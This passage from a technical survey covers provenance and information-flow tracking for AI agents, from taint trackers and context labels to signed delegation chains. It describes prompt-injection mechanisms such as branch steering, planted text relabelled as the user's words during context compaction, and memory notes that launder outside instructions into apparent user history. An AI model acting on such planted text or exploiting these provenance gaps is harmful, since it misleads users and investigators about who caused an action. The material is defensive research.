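| Dytan (2007) | Machine instructions | About 30x; 50x with branches |
| TaintDroid (2010) | Variables in Android applications | 1.14x; 1.32x in the later version |
| Minemu (2011) | Machine instructions | 1.5x to 3x |
| libdft (2012) | Machine instructions | 1.14x to 6.03x for command-line tools |
| HardTaint (2024) | Selected parts of a program's execution | About 1.09x |
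| Shar (2026) | Operations in a language's runtime | 1.85x for JavaScript |

The tests differ too much for a ranking, but byte-level tracking no longer has to make a program thirty times slower.

Besides marking values, Shar adds a point to a small provenance graph each time an operation derives a marked value, so an investigator can follow a value back through the program to its source. Shar found 95.5% of 493 known flaws in JavaScript packages and raised no false alarms on the repaired versions. This is strong evidence that it can follow data from an input to a dangerous call, but weaker evidence that it can attribute effects to an agent, because influence can take forms that a flaw detector may safely ignore. For instance, Shar's rule for `startsWith`, which tests how a piece of text begins, removes the mark from the yes-or-no answer. If a program deletes records whenever the agent's text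 begins with a certain word, the deletion would carry no mark.

Shar's marks also disappear when data passes through a file, unless someone writes a rule that stores them under the file's path. Even with that rule, renaming the file would lose the marks.

### Programs the agent wrote and programs it only used

Byte-level tracking helps least with the agent's own code. If the agent compiles a program that contains the line `limit = 90`, libdft treats the 90 as clean, because its rule for constants relies on the program being trustworthy. An interpreter reads a script as data, so text in `report.sh`, such as a folder name, can keep its mark as the shell copies it into a command. But the interpreter chooses each operation by branching on the script's text, so the script's influence on how the sales figures are filtered or sorted is implicit. In both cases the agent decided everything the program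 does, so the process label {a} is the accurate one.

Short shell pipelines also gain little from byte-level tracking. In `cut -d, -f2 sales.csv | sort | wc -l`, each program reads one stream and writes one stream, so there are seldom different sources of data to tell apart. If `wc -l` counts lines by testing for line breaks and adding 1 each time, the count depends entirely on the input but is unmarked, so byte-level tracking would lose a tag that the process label keeps. It would also slow such brief programs a lot, because Pin has to translate code before its first use and saves time only when the code runs again.

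An agent's script might mix languages by calling a Python program, a JavaScript tool and a compiled uploader. Runtime trackers such as Shar need an adapter for each language, and someone has to pass the marks along at every pipe and file. A machine-level tracker covers all three programs with one set of rules but performs poorly with interpreters. On a JavaScript test, libdft slowed Firefox by a factor of about 14, partly because Pin was translating code that the browser was generating as it ran. Taint-Exchange builds on libdft to send marks along with the data between processes and machines. None of these trackers can follow data through the language model. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) points out that the model may summarise a text or merely use it to choose the next action.

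The best candidates for this kind of tracking are programs that the agent used but did not write, and that mix its data with other people's. Examples are spreadsheets, databases and the upload tool.

### Replaying a disputed run

Few such programs need byte-level tracking all the time. Suppose the upload tool takes arguments from `report.sh` and further options from a settings file that the user wrote a year ago. The tool sends the storage service a request to delete records, and the user and the agent's supplier disagree about which file the delete instruction came from. The process label is {a} in either case, because the tool received the agent's arguments.

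An investigator can answer this by running the tool again with finer tracking:

1. Recover the script, the settings and the report as they were that night, and check them against any stored hashes.
2. Supply the original time and the service's original replies, since either may affect what the tool does.
3. Connect the tool to a stand-in for the storage service, so that the replay doesn't delete anything.
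4. Give the arguments the tag a and the settings a different tag, and run the tool under the tracker.
5. Check that the new request matches the original, and read the tags on the delete instruction.

The tool probably compares each argument with a list of known options and sets an internal switch, so the flow from argument to switch is implicit. The investigator therefore has to track branches, at least in the part of the program that reads options. At Dytan's 50-fold slowdown, a two-minute upload would take 100 minutes, which is acceptable for a single run but too slow for every night.

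A second run can check the result without relying on tags. The investigator removes the delete option from the script's arguments, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the request changes. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, lists research systems for both approaches: RAIN (2017) tracks information flow between processes on demand, and LDX (2016) infers causes from a dual execution. If both files turned on deletion, removing one option would change nothing, and the tags on the switch might identify only the file the tool read last. The investigator should therefore test removing each option separately and then both together.

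Replay is possible only if somebody kept the inputs. Without them, a provenance graph still allows a weaker form of replay. *Retrofitting Applications with Provenance-Based Security Monitoring* (2016) notes that an investigator can put different marks on a recorded graph and work out where they would have spread, without running the program again. The result can be no more detailed than the graph, so a graph that records only whole processes would not separate the arguments from the settings.

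For everyday recording, labels on processes and files are enough if the investigator only needs to know which session was involved, if the agent wrote the program, or if a false link would waste only a few minutes of the investigator's time. A long-running service that handles many people's requests needs finer tracking. Dividing its work into execution units, as BEEP does, is usually a better first step than tracking every byte. Irshad and colleagues had reduced the slowdown from their own version of unit division to 18% by its last evaluation.

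## Carrying labels through the language model and its memory

Suppose that before writing `report.sh`, the agent read the user's request, the first lines of `sales.csv`, a colleague's email about the layout, and a public help page about the upload tool. One line of the script tells the upload tool to make the shared folder match the local one. The session's tag *a* shows that the agent wrote that line, but not whether the idea came from the request, the email, the help page or the model's training. The source matters a good deal in deciding who was at fault.

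Ordinary taint tracking can't separate these sources, because a model can use a text without copying any of it. The help page may have described the option in German, or the agent may have chosen this upload tool only because the page recommended it. A tracker that looks for copied bytes would miss the page's influence in both cases. Tracking bytes inside the model would mark everything, because the attention mechanism lets every input affect the output, as Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*.

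### One label for the whole context

The safe rule treats each response as a product of everything in the model's context, the text it receives before responding:

L(output) = L(c₁) ⊔ L(c₂) ⊔ … ⊔ L(cₙ)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the messages, files and tool results in the context. The tag u marks the private sales figures, as before, while m marks the colleague's email and w marks the help page. The user's request has no tag, so `report.sh` gets {a, u, m, w}. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label propagation through language models as an open problem and says that a tracker can currently assume only this union.

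Because the earlier conversation stays in the context, every command and file the agent produces after reading the help page carries w, including those that have nothing to do with uploading. This is called label creep. Late in a long session, all outputs have the same label, and an investigator can learn from it only what the agent had read by then.

Label creep also makes labels hard to act on. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks that plant instructions in the data. When they labelled the whole context and applied security policies to each tool call, the agent completed 37.5% of the banking tasks, down from 98.8%.

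### FIDES

Costa and colleagues' remedy, FIDES, keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context. In the weekly-report example it would work like this:

1. The agent fetches the help page. The page carries w and the context does not, so FIDES stores the page in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The model asks a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, to find the upload command in the page. The answer goes into another variable, also labelled {w}.
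3. The model calls the tool that writes `report.sh` and passes it the second variable's name. FIDES substitutes the text, with its label, just before the call.

FIDES labels the call and each of its arguments separately. The record would therefore show that the upload command depended on the help page but the decision to write a script did not. If the main model has to see the text, it can open the variable, which raises the label of the whole context.

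FIDES can also include an answer's type in its label. A yes-or-no answer from an untrusted page carries at most one bit of information, so a policy may allow it where it would block free text. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the planner they evaluated.

The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that for any fixed sequence of steps, changing the secret data does not change the public results. The guarantee does not cover which steps the agent takes, and the secret data may still affect that choice. The proof treats the model as deterministic, and the design assumes that user messages, system messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the data is labeled correctly.

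With policy checks on, no attack in the benchmark succeeded against FIDES, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks. The labels in this test were unusually good, though. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, and nobody labelling real email has such a list. The ordinary agent also stopped every attack once it had the same checks, so the benefit of hiding text is that the agent can finish more of its work:

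| Tasks completed with GPT-4o, no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse on travel because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its travel score rose to 68%. Better models can't remove the whole loss, because in over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks the right next step depends on what the data contains.

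### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls. For the script, a simplified plan might be:

```
page = fetch("upload tool help")
cmd = ask_quarantined("Which command uploads a file?", page)
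write_file("report.sh", cmd)
```

The author of the help page can influence the value of `cmd` but can't add a fourth line to the plan. The interpreter records each value's sources and who may read it, and runs a policy function before every tool call. The sources recorded for `cmd` would include the help page, so an investigator could trace that line of the script back to the page.

Plans with branches are harder to protect because untrusted data can decide which branch runs, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls branch steering. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two related gaps in CaMeL's tracking. First, CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so it misses the influence of skipped assignments. Dytan handles these with dummy assignments. Second, CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can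 depend on secret data, and nothing tracks that information from one attempt to the next.

To repair these gaps, the labels have to cover the program's decisions as well as its data. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that persist across requests, labels each step s of a plan with

λ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the variables the step uses and pc is the label of the context in which it runs, such as the condition of a branch. A checker also has to cover skipped assignments, and the retry loop has to move inside the tracked program.

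CaMeL has no soundness theorem comparable to the one for FIDES. When Garby and colleagues reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, its policies blocked every attack in the completed runs. But with them, CaMeL finished only 18 of 48 ordinary runs (37.5%) with each of the two models tested, about half as many as without policies. The fixed plan alone protects against many attacks, because in 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's task.

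Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with CaMeL's policies on, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Their noninterference theorem covers every program in their language, including code that the model generates. Randori completes more tasks partly because its plans can endorse an untrusted value, which allows the value to be used in a sensitive action. For attribution, the endorsement should be recorded as an extra mark, like the r for a reviewed script.

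Planning once also saves a lot of computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version. The FIDES version sends the full history back to the planner at every step. A single plan suits the weekly report better than debugging, where the agent must read each error message before choosing what to try next.

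### Dropping inputs that did not matter

Siddiqui and colleagues start from the full label and look for inputs they can remove. Let x be the request, C the full context and y the model's answer. For a less restrictive label L′, let C′ be the part of the context labelled L′ or lower. The label L′ is acceptable if

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

where U measures how well the model predicts y and λ is a tolerance, here a number and not a label. They use negative perplexity for U, and perplexity is low when the model finds a text predictable. Suppose the perplexity of the script is 1.30 with all the inputs and 1.38 without the help page. The difference is 0.08, so with a tolerance of 0.2 the system can drop w. If the perplexity without the page were 2.10, the difference would be 0.80 and w would have to stay.

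Because this test can be wrong, the system has the model write the script again without the help page and returns only the new version, rather than putting a shorter label on the old one. The new script can't contain anything taken from the page, even if the page held hostile instructions, because the model didn't receive the page when writing it. A small dependence remains because the system decided to drop the page after a test that included it.

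An investigator can't get this guarantee for a script that ran last night, because it is too late to replace the script. They could still run the test on a stored transcript to estimate whether the page mattered.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2 models and assumed that the input labels were correct. Of 20 agent conversations where the answer did not need the untrusted source, the method found a better label in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. The rewritten answers were as close to the reference answers as the originals were. On pairs of news articles, the smaller model found the better label in about 57% of the cases where one existed. In about 23% of the cases where it proposed a better label, it had dropped a source that the answer needed. The rewritten answer's label is still correct in those cases, but the answer may be worse.

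Asking the model which documents it used was much less reliable than the influence test. In a synthetic test with 14 documents per question, asking gave exactly the right labels for 1.6% of questions with the smaller model and 12.7% with the larger one. The influence test did so for 85.9% of questions with either model.

The influence test takes little computation when there are only two labels, such as trusted and untrusted. If every document has its own tag, the number of possible labels doubles with each added document, reaching 16,384 for 14 documents. Attribution needs separate tags, so it takes much more computation. An attacker can also add distracting material that prevents the system from finding a better label.

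*GIF* (2026) measures flow through the model directly, by how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part of the input. In one example, it certified that an address had contributed nothing to the output, while an attention-based measure gave it a 9% share. The guarantee covers only small changes to the actual input, not every text that could have taken its place.

### Reconstructing influence afterwards

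NeuroTaint, from April 2026, analyzes a completed log and doesn't block anything. Cai and colleagues build a provenance graph of tool calls and memory operations and store the labels alongside the agent's memories, so that a later session can recover them. If the agent made a sensitive call, such as sending an email, NeuroTaint looks for evidence that an earlier untrusted source influenced it. It first compares content in four ways, and uses a language model only if those comparisons find nothing.

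To measure this, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content is supposed to reach or influence a sensitive call in 200 of them. Grouped by the main evidence needed to find the influence, the results were:

| Evidence | How NeuroTaint looks for it | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | Adds a unique code to the source and searches for it in the call | 15 of 15 |
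| Shared text | Measures the longest common subsequence | 45 of 45 |
| Similar meaning | Compares numerical representations of the two texts | 75 of 85 |
| Similar fragment | Makes the same comparison a few sentences at a time | 15 of 15 |
| Changed decision | Asks a language model whether the agent would have made the call without the source | 37 of 40 |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 cases, a recall of 0.935. It also raised 16 false alarms, so its precision was 187/203, or 0.921. Most of the false alarms came from calls that shared the source's topic or used facts the model already knew. The audit averaged 0.25 seconds per execution unit, and each question to the language model used about 457 tokens.

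A FIDES-style baseline scored 0.505 for precision and 0.540 for recall. The comparison isn't quite fair to FIDES, which is meant to stop unsafe flows, not to identify which possible flows occurred. The benchmark's labels also describe what each scenario was designed to produce, but stronger agents sometimes ignored the planted content. NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6, partly because there was less influence to find.

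NeuroTaint's precision would probably be much lower in everyday use, because half the test scenarios contained real influence. It wrongly flagged 16 of the 200 clean scenarios, or 8%. If one in a hundred pairs of source and call had a real link, and the error rates stayed the same, about 11% of its alarms would be correct.

NeuroTaint's individual verdicts also need care. Comparing meanings gives weak evidence when texts are short. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that such methods fail on short or restructured outputs, and the option in `report.sh` is only one word. To detect changed decisions, NeuroTaint uses another model to predict what the agent would have done, rather than rerunning the agent. The confidence score is that model's own uncalibrated estimate.

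An enforced label is based on a record of which texts were in the context when the model responded. If the tracker works and w is missing from a script's label, the help page did not reach the script by any path the tracker covers. A low similarity score doesn't rule out a source. An investigator can therefore use the labels to exclude sources and then use NeuroTaint to decide which remaining sources to examine first.

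### Semantic laundering

Agents also rewrite what they have read in order to remember it, and the label can disappear in the rewriting. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, give a formal definition of this loss. Let T(t) be the set of taints on a text t, and let φ be a transformation by a language model, such as a summary or a translation. Semantic laundering occurs when

T(φ(t)) ⊂ T(t)

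although the meaning survives. The output then has strictly fewer taints than the input. In their example, a note about fixing a bug in the confidential Project Titan becomes "Improved login security" after two rewrites. A tracker that recognises the secret by the word "Titan" loses it at the first rewrite. The condition about meaning is important, because correctly dropping the tag of an unused help page would also shrink the set.

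Wu and Gong's repair attaches taints to the data's source rather than its wording. If every rewrite inherits the tags of all its inputs, the recorded tags always include all the true ones. This is the union rule again, with the same label creep, and it works only if the tracker observes every rewrite.

A tracker should attach its labels before the harness discards the original text, because checking only the finished summary can miss the original's influence. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of simulated discussions that differed only in whether one participant was hostile. The summaries of the hostile discussions passed a standard toxicity check, but agents that read them still wrote more toxic replies than agents that read the neutral summaries. Cleaning the text before summarising it substantially reduced this effect,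 while cleaning only the finished summary could leave it in place.

### Long-term memory

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, studied agents that condense their experience into short notes for later tasks. A recommendation on the help page might become the note "the user syncs the shared folder after each report", which the agent would take for the user's habit in a later session. In cases derived from AgentDojo, 95.8% to 100% of the notes presented outside material as user history, an established workflow or something similarly authoritative. This happened with all six models used to write the notes.

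Their proposed firewall, PPMF, stores each note with its source, level of trust and history in fields that the model can't edit. The levels run from unknown through external, trusted tool, user history and user-confirmed to system. A claim q in a note gets no more authority than its least trusted source:

authority(q) ≤ min {authority(o) : o supports q}

If the note about syncing is based on both a past conversation and the help page, its authority is "external". PPMF allows an external note to support reading, but requires a source the user has confirmed for any action that changes something. The agent could therefore use the note to find the shared folder, but would need the user's confirmation before running a sync that deletes files.

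PPMF finds the sources behind a planned action by following stored pointers. If there are none, it matches details such as file names, accounts and web addresses. If several notes match, it uses the least trusted. In the tests, no unauthorised high-risk action passed the gate. On most of the same cases, a filter that looked for injected instructions did no better than no defence, because the notes no longer contained obvious instructions.

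The result depends on the platform having recorded every source correctly, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that forged or wrong metadata breaks the protection. The user had already confirmed the harmless high-risk actions in the main tests, so those tests didn't measure how often PPMF would interrupt a real user to ask for confirmation.

### Coding agents that summarise their own history

Coding agents face the same problem within a single session. When the context fills up, the harness has a model summarise the conversation, discards the original and continues from the summary. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, October 2026) compares how nine open-source harnesses prepare the conversation for summarising.

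| How the harness passes on the history | Harnesses | Planted text recorded as the user's words |
|---|---|---|
| One plain text, with written labels for who spoke | pi, opencode, Cline, Aider, OpenHands | 87–100% |
| Separate messages, each with its role in a data field | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0% |

Harnesses that merge everything into one text don't distinguish their own speaker labels from similar-looking text inside a file or web page. The text's origin is lost before the summarising model sees the conversation, so a better model can't recover it. In harnesses that keep messages separate, the planted text often reached the summary too, but the summary attributed it to a document.

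Most of these tests used the harnesses' real summarising prompts and message formats on staged conversations, with a language model judging the summaries. A second model agreed with the judge on all 18 sampled summaries.

The most direct fix is to keep each message's role in a separate field. A harness that must produce plain text can instead escape anything in a file or web page that looks like a speaker label. Dabirsiaghi also tested a check that compares each statement the summary attributes to the user with the user's actual messages, which the harness still holds in memory. The check caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of the legitimate content. An instruction telling the summarising model to ignore planted commands stopped only 13–25%.

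Keeping the roles separate lets the summarising model see who said what, but its summary is still ordinary text. Under the union rule, a summary of the whole conversation carries every tag from that conversation, even on the lines that restate the user's request. The harness can avoid this by summarising the user's messages and the outside material in separate model calls and storing each summary with its own label. This requires extra calls and may lose connections between the two, but the user's instructions stay free of w after the original conversation is gone.

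## Keeping the chain when work passes to sub-agents and remote services

When the upload tool sends its request at two in the morning, the user's kernel can't record what the request does on the storage service. The request has a valid credential, and the service carries it out. If the credential is the user's own, the deletion appears in the service's log as the user's. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warned the US standards agency NIST that an agent using a person's credentials is indistinguishable from that person in every audit log.

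To connect the service's log to the records on the user's machine, five kinds of information have to cross the network:

| What has to cross | In the weekly report | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The task's identity | Tonight's run of the weekly report | Which requests belong together |
| The acting agent | The upload tool, and the coding agent before it | Which software sent the request and who passed the work on |
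| The person or organisation it acts for | The user | Whose authority the tool used |
| The limits of that authority | Adding files to the shared folder | Whether the task included deleting anything |
| The data labels | {u, a, b} | Whether private figures, the agent or its sub-agent may have influenced the request |

The service may not need all of this in readable form. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. She worries that shared identifiers would let different services combine their records of one person's activities, including what that person was trying to achieve. The user's monitor can reduce this risk by sending each service a different random identifier and keeping, on the user's machine, the list that links these identifiers to the session.

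### Trace identifiers

The simplest link is a trace identifier, a random number that each program copies into the requests it makes. In the common Trace Context format, a `traceparent` header holds a 16-byte identifier for the whole trace and an 8-byte identifier for the operation that sent the request. If the service logs both, an investigator can search the user's records for the same numbers. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) uses a similar structure, a tree of traces, to keep each action attached to the agent that performed it when work passes between agents.

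For the weekly report, the trace identifier also has to be available when the job runs later. The harness can put it in the agent's shell, but cron starts the night job in a fresh environment without it. The adapter that already looks up the label of the job's table entry can set the identifier at the same time.

A trace identifier helps an investigator find related events when everyone cooperates, but it does not prove who sent a request. Any program that has seen the identifier can copy it, and any service along the way can discard it and start a new trace. If the user and the storage company disagree, they need a record that neither could have written alone.

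### Naming earlier actors in a token

Many services use OAuth, a framework that gives a program limited access to an account without the user's password. The program presents an access token from an authorization server. Under IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), also known as RFC 8693, a program can trade one token for another that suits the next service. (The IETF is the body that develops most internet standards.)

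What the new token reveals depends on the request. If the program submits only a token for the user, the server can issue another token for the user, and the program impersonates the user at the next service. If it also submits a token for itself, the server can issue one that identifies both. The program then appears in an "act" claim, short for actor, and earlier actors appear in further claims nested inside it:

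```
{
  "sub": "user@example.com",
  "scope": "folder.add",
  "act": {
    "sub": "upload-tool",
    "act": {
      "sub": "coding-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

Here the upload tool is the current actor, the coding agent came before it, and both act for the user. Under the standard, a service that controls access must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor, because earlier actors are "informational only". The storage service may therefore refuse the request because of the upload tool, but not because the coding agent appears in the history.

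An investigator can still use that history if it is clear who vouches for it. The authorization server wrote the list, and the coding agent did not sign its own entry. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain over several exchanges. One server may copy the earlier actors into the new token while another leaves them out, so a short chain doesn't show that few agents were involved. The draft proposes six profiles to fill this gap, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose.

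Theft is a separate problem because many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. If a stranger copies the upload tool's token from a log file, their requests will carry the same "act" claim as the tool's own. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and extensions such as DPoP, which make the sender prove it holds a matching private key.

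Permissions should also shrink as work is passed on. If P₁ is the set of permissions the user gives the coding agent, P₂ the set the agent gives the night job and P₃ the set the job gives the upload tool, then

P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁

A tool that only needs to add a file should not be able to delete others. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (IETF draft, August 2026) explains that often only the issuer's own policy enforces this limit. A service in another organisation cannot check the limit from the token and usually has no prior agreement with the issuer.

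### A signed record at each hop

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), short for Human Delegation Provenance, proposes a token that carries the whole chain and that a service can check without contacting a server. The token contains the person's identity, the authorised purpose and its limits, a session identifier, an expiry time, and a list of hops. Each hop records an agent, a time, a short description of the action and the hop it came from.

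Suppose the user authorises the weekly report at 15:00, with a limit of three hops:

- **h₁:** the coding agent writes and schedules `report.sh`.
- **h₂:** the night job runs `report.sh`.
- **h₃:** the upload tool uploads the finished report.

The issuer, which creates the token, first signs everything except the hops. Each hop then gets a signature that covers this root signature R, all the earlier hops with their signatures, and the new hop:

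```
R  = sign(header, person, scope)
s1 = sign(R, h1)
s2 = sign(R, h1, s1, h2)
s3 = sign(R, h1, s1, h2, s2, h3)
```

If someone changes h₁ to hide that the agent scheduled the script, s₁ no longer matches, and neither do s₂ and s₃. Removing h₂ breaks s₃ and leaves a gap in the numbering. But anyone can remove h₃ without detection, because no later signature covers it and the shorter chain is still valid. The storage service can guard against this by keeping the complete token it received with the request.

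A service that receives the token at 02:00 makes seven checks in order:

| Check | Result for the night job |
|---|---|
| Protocol version | Passes |
| Expiry | Passes, 11 hours into the default 24 |
| Root signature | Passes |
| Hop numbers | Pass, with no gaps or repeats |
| Hop signatures | Pass |
| Maximum number of hops | Passes, with three used |
| Session | Fails, because the token belongs to the afternoon's session |

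The session check prevents someone from reusing a stolen token elsewhere, but it also rejects a job that was meant to run after the session. Next week's run would also fail the expiry check. A longer expiry time would not solve the session problem and would keep a stolen token usable for longer. It is better to issue a new token for each run, with the earlier token's identifier in its signed header, which HDP allows. Since the user is asleep at 02:00, the new token should record that it is based on a standing permission rather than a new decision by the user.

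A more serious weakness of the current version of HDP as evidence is that the issuer's key signs every hop. The signature on h₃ therefore shows that the issuer recorded an action by the upload tool, not that the tool took it. Dalugoda acknowledges this and plans separate keys for agents in the next version. The descriptions are also unverified, so h₃ could read "upload the finished report" even if the tool deleted files, and every signature would still be valid.

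Dalugoda estimates that checking ten hops takes less than two milliseconds, which is short compared with a model's response time, and that such a token occupies about 4 to 8 KB. Neither figure comes from an experiment.

### Why the parent has to sign too

Giving each agent's operator its own key solves the single-issuer problem but creates another if someone steals a key. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) examines this case. In the paper, a deployer is the service that hosts an agent and controls its signing key. The deployer's software fills in and signs two kinds of evidence: a hash of the exact bytes the deployer released, and a record of which agent delegated to which. The agent has no access to the key, for much the same reason that it should not have the right to remove its tag.

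Suppose company A hosts the coding agent and company B hosts the sub-agent that lays out the report. Liu and Yu compare three ways to record the delegation:

- **Signed list:** B's record includes a hash of A's record, and B signs the result.
- **Merkle chain:** B's record includes one combined hash of all the earlier records, and B signs the result. This structure can allow someone to prove that one record belongs to the chain without revealing all the others.
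- **Co-signed graph:** A and B both sign a statement that contains the hash of A's record and the contents of B's.

All three reveal later changes to the chain as long as the keys are safe. In the signed list, a thief who steals B's key can make it appear that A's agent asked B to do something harmful. The thief hashes any of A's records, puts the hash in a new record and signs it with B's key. The new record passes every check because the format doesn't require A's approval. The Merkle chain has the same weakness because the thief can also compute the combined hash.

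In the co-signed graph, both companies have to sign

τ = (purpose, H(v_A), v_B)

where v_A and v_B are the two records, H is the hash function, and the purpose is a fixed text that prevents anyone from reusing the signatures in another protocol. For simplicity, v_B here leaves out the signatures that the companies are still creating. The thief can produce B's signature on τ but not A's. An old signature from A doesn't help, because v_B includes the hash of B's output and a number used only once, so a new record gives a different τ. Liu and Yu prove that a thief who has only the child's key succeeds with negligible probability against the co-signed graph and with probability one against the other two designs.

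They also measured the costs. The first column of times covers only the check on the chain, at a depth of five. The second covers a complete task in which one agent called another, which used a tool and a local language model:

| Design | Chain check | Complete task | Size of evidence | Invented parent after theft of child's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | None | 770.8 ms | None | Nothing to check |
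| Signed list | 24.3 µs | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Merkle chain | 72.7 µs | Not tested | Not tested | Accepted |
| Co-signed graph | 499.2 µs | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

The co-signed graph took about 20 times as long to check as the signed list, but complete tasks were slightly faster with it. The difference in task time is probably due to chance, because each design was tested on 30 tasks and the model took up most of the time. In a test on three Amazon servers, creating the co-signed evidence took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking it took 5.0, excluding the time for encrypted connections and a key-management service. The test programs all belonged to the researchers, so the figures don't include delays that separate organisations might cause each other.

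The co-signed graph also needs A's signing service to be online when the delegation happens. The agent's session doesn't need to be open, because the deployer signs, not the agent. If A refuses or doesn't answer in time, the delegation stops. If the signing service is down when a 02:00 job tries to delegate, the report won't be produced.

Co-signing is most useful between organisations. If one deployer runs the coding agent, the night job and the upload tool, its key signs all the links between them, and a thief with that key can rewrite all of those links. Co-signing between two organisations also fails if a thief has both their keys. It also depends on a controlled list of approved deployers, because a thief who could register a new deployer would not need to steal a key.

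### What a signature proves

If the key and the signing software are sound, a valid signature from the user's machine on the upload request proves that the machine released exactly those bytes. If the storage company says the request included a deletion and the user denies it, the company can produce the request, and anyone can compare its hash with the signed one. This shows whether the script requested the deletion, but not whether the service's retention rule would have deleted the records anyway.

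A co-signature adds proof that a particular organisation authorised a particular handoff, but not that the agent's decision caused the request. The signatures would be equally valid whether the delete option came from the user's settings file or from a web page that the agent had read. Liu and Yu state that a signature cannot show that an output was harmless, and recommend their evidence for investigations after the event.

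Authorising a handoff also does not authorise everything that follows it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. They recommend keeping one graph of who passed authority to whom and another of where content came from, and checking both at each tool call.

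For the deletion, the authority graph would lead from the storage service through the upload tool and the coding agent to the user. The provenance graph might lead from the delete option to the help page. An investigator who had only the authority graph could easily blame the user for an instruction that a stranger wrote. If the user's machine also signed the label {u, a, b}, the signed request would connect the two graphs by pointing to the session whose records contain the rest of the history. Signing the label would not correct any error made by the tracker that produced it.

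### Sending labels to another machine

DStar, which Nickolai Zeldovich, Silas Boyd-Wickizer and David Mazières introduced in 2008, extended decentralized labels across a network. Each machine runs a program called an exporter, which handles all labelled messages to and from other machines. The name of a tag includes the public key of the exporter that created it, so two machines cannot create the same tag by accident and no central office has to assign names. A tag's owner can trust another machine with the tag by signing a certificate for that machine's exporter.

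If the weekly report went to a second machine that ran DStar, the steps would be:

1. The exporter on the user's machine looks up the network-wide names of the tags on the report.
2. It checks that the second machine has a certificate for the private-data tag u, and refuses to send the report if it does not.
3. It sends the report and its label over a protected connection.
4. The receiving exporter translates the names into local tags and attaches them to the data before any other program can read it.

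A tracker can skip the check in step 2 for a and b, just as it can skip Flume's check at the network. It still has to trust the second machine to keep the tags.

A certificate shows that an owner trusts a machine, but not that the machine is running the right software. *Grimlock*, a design by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (May 2026), addresses this with attestation, in which a machine's hardware signs a description of the software it started with. Each agent runs in its own protected virtual machine, and eBPF programs send all its network traffic through a guard on the same host, without requiring changes to the agent's code.

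When one agent contacts another, their guards first set up an ordinary encrypted connection and derive a value from it:

cb = Exporter(TLS, label, ctx)

Exporter is a standard function of the encryption protocol TLS, and "label" is a fixed text, unlike the labels in information flow control. The context ctx contains a fresh random number, the intended receiver and the requested permissions. The receiving side returns hardware evidence that includes a hash of cb. If a verifier accepts the evidence, it issues a short-lived token for that connection. The receiving guard checks the token again and only then passes the decrypted data to its agent. A stolen token would fail the check on a different connection, because cb would be different.

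Grimlock's tokens carry permissions but no data labels. Adding a label to the token would be a natural extension, since the guard already sits where a DStar exporter would. Wu and colleagues give no measurements of speed or accuracy, so it is unclear how well the design would handle many short connections. Both ends also need to run guards, which an ordinary storage company is unlikely to do for one customer's agent.

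### When the receiver ignores the label

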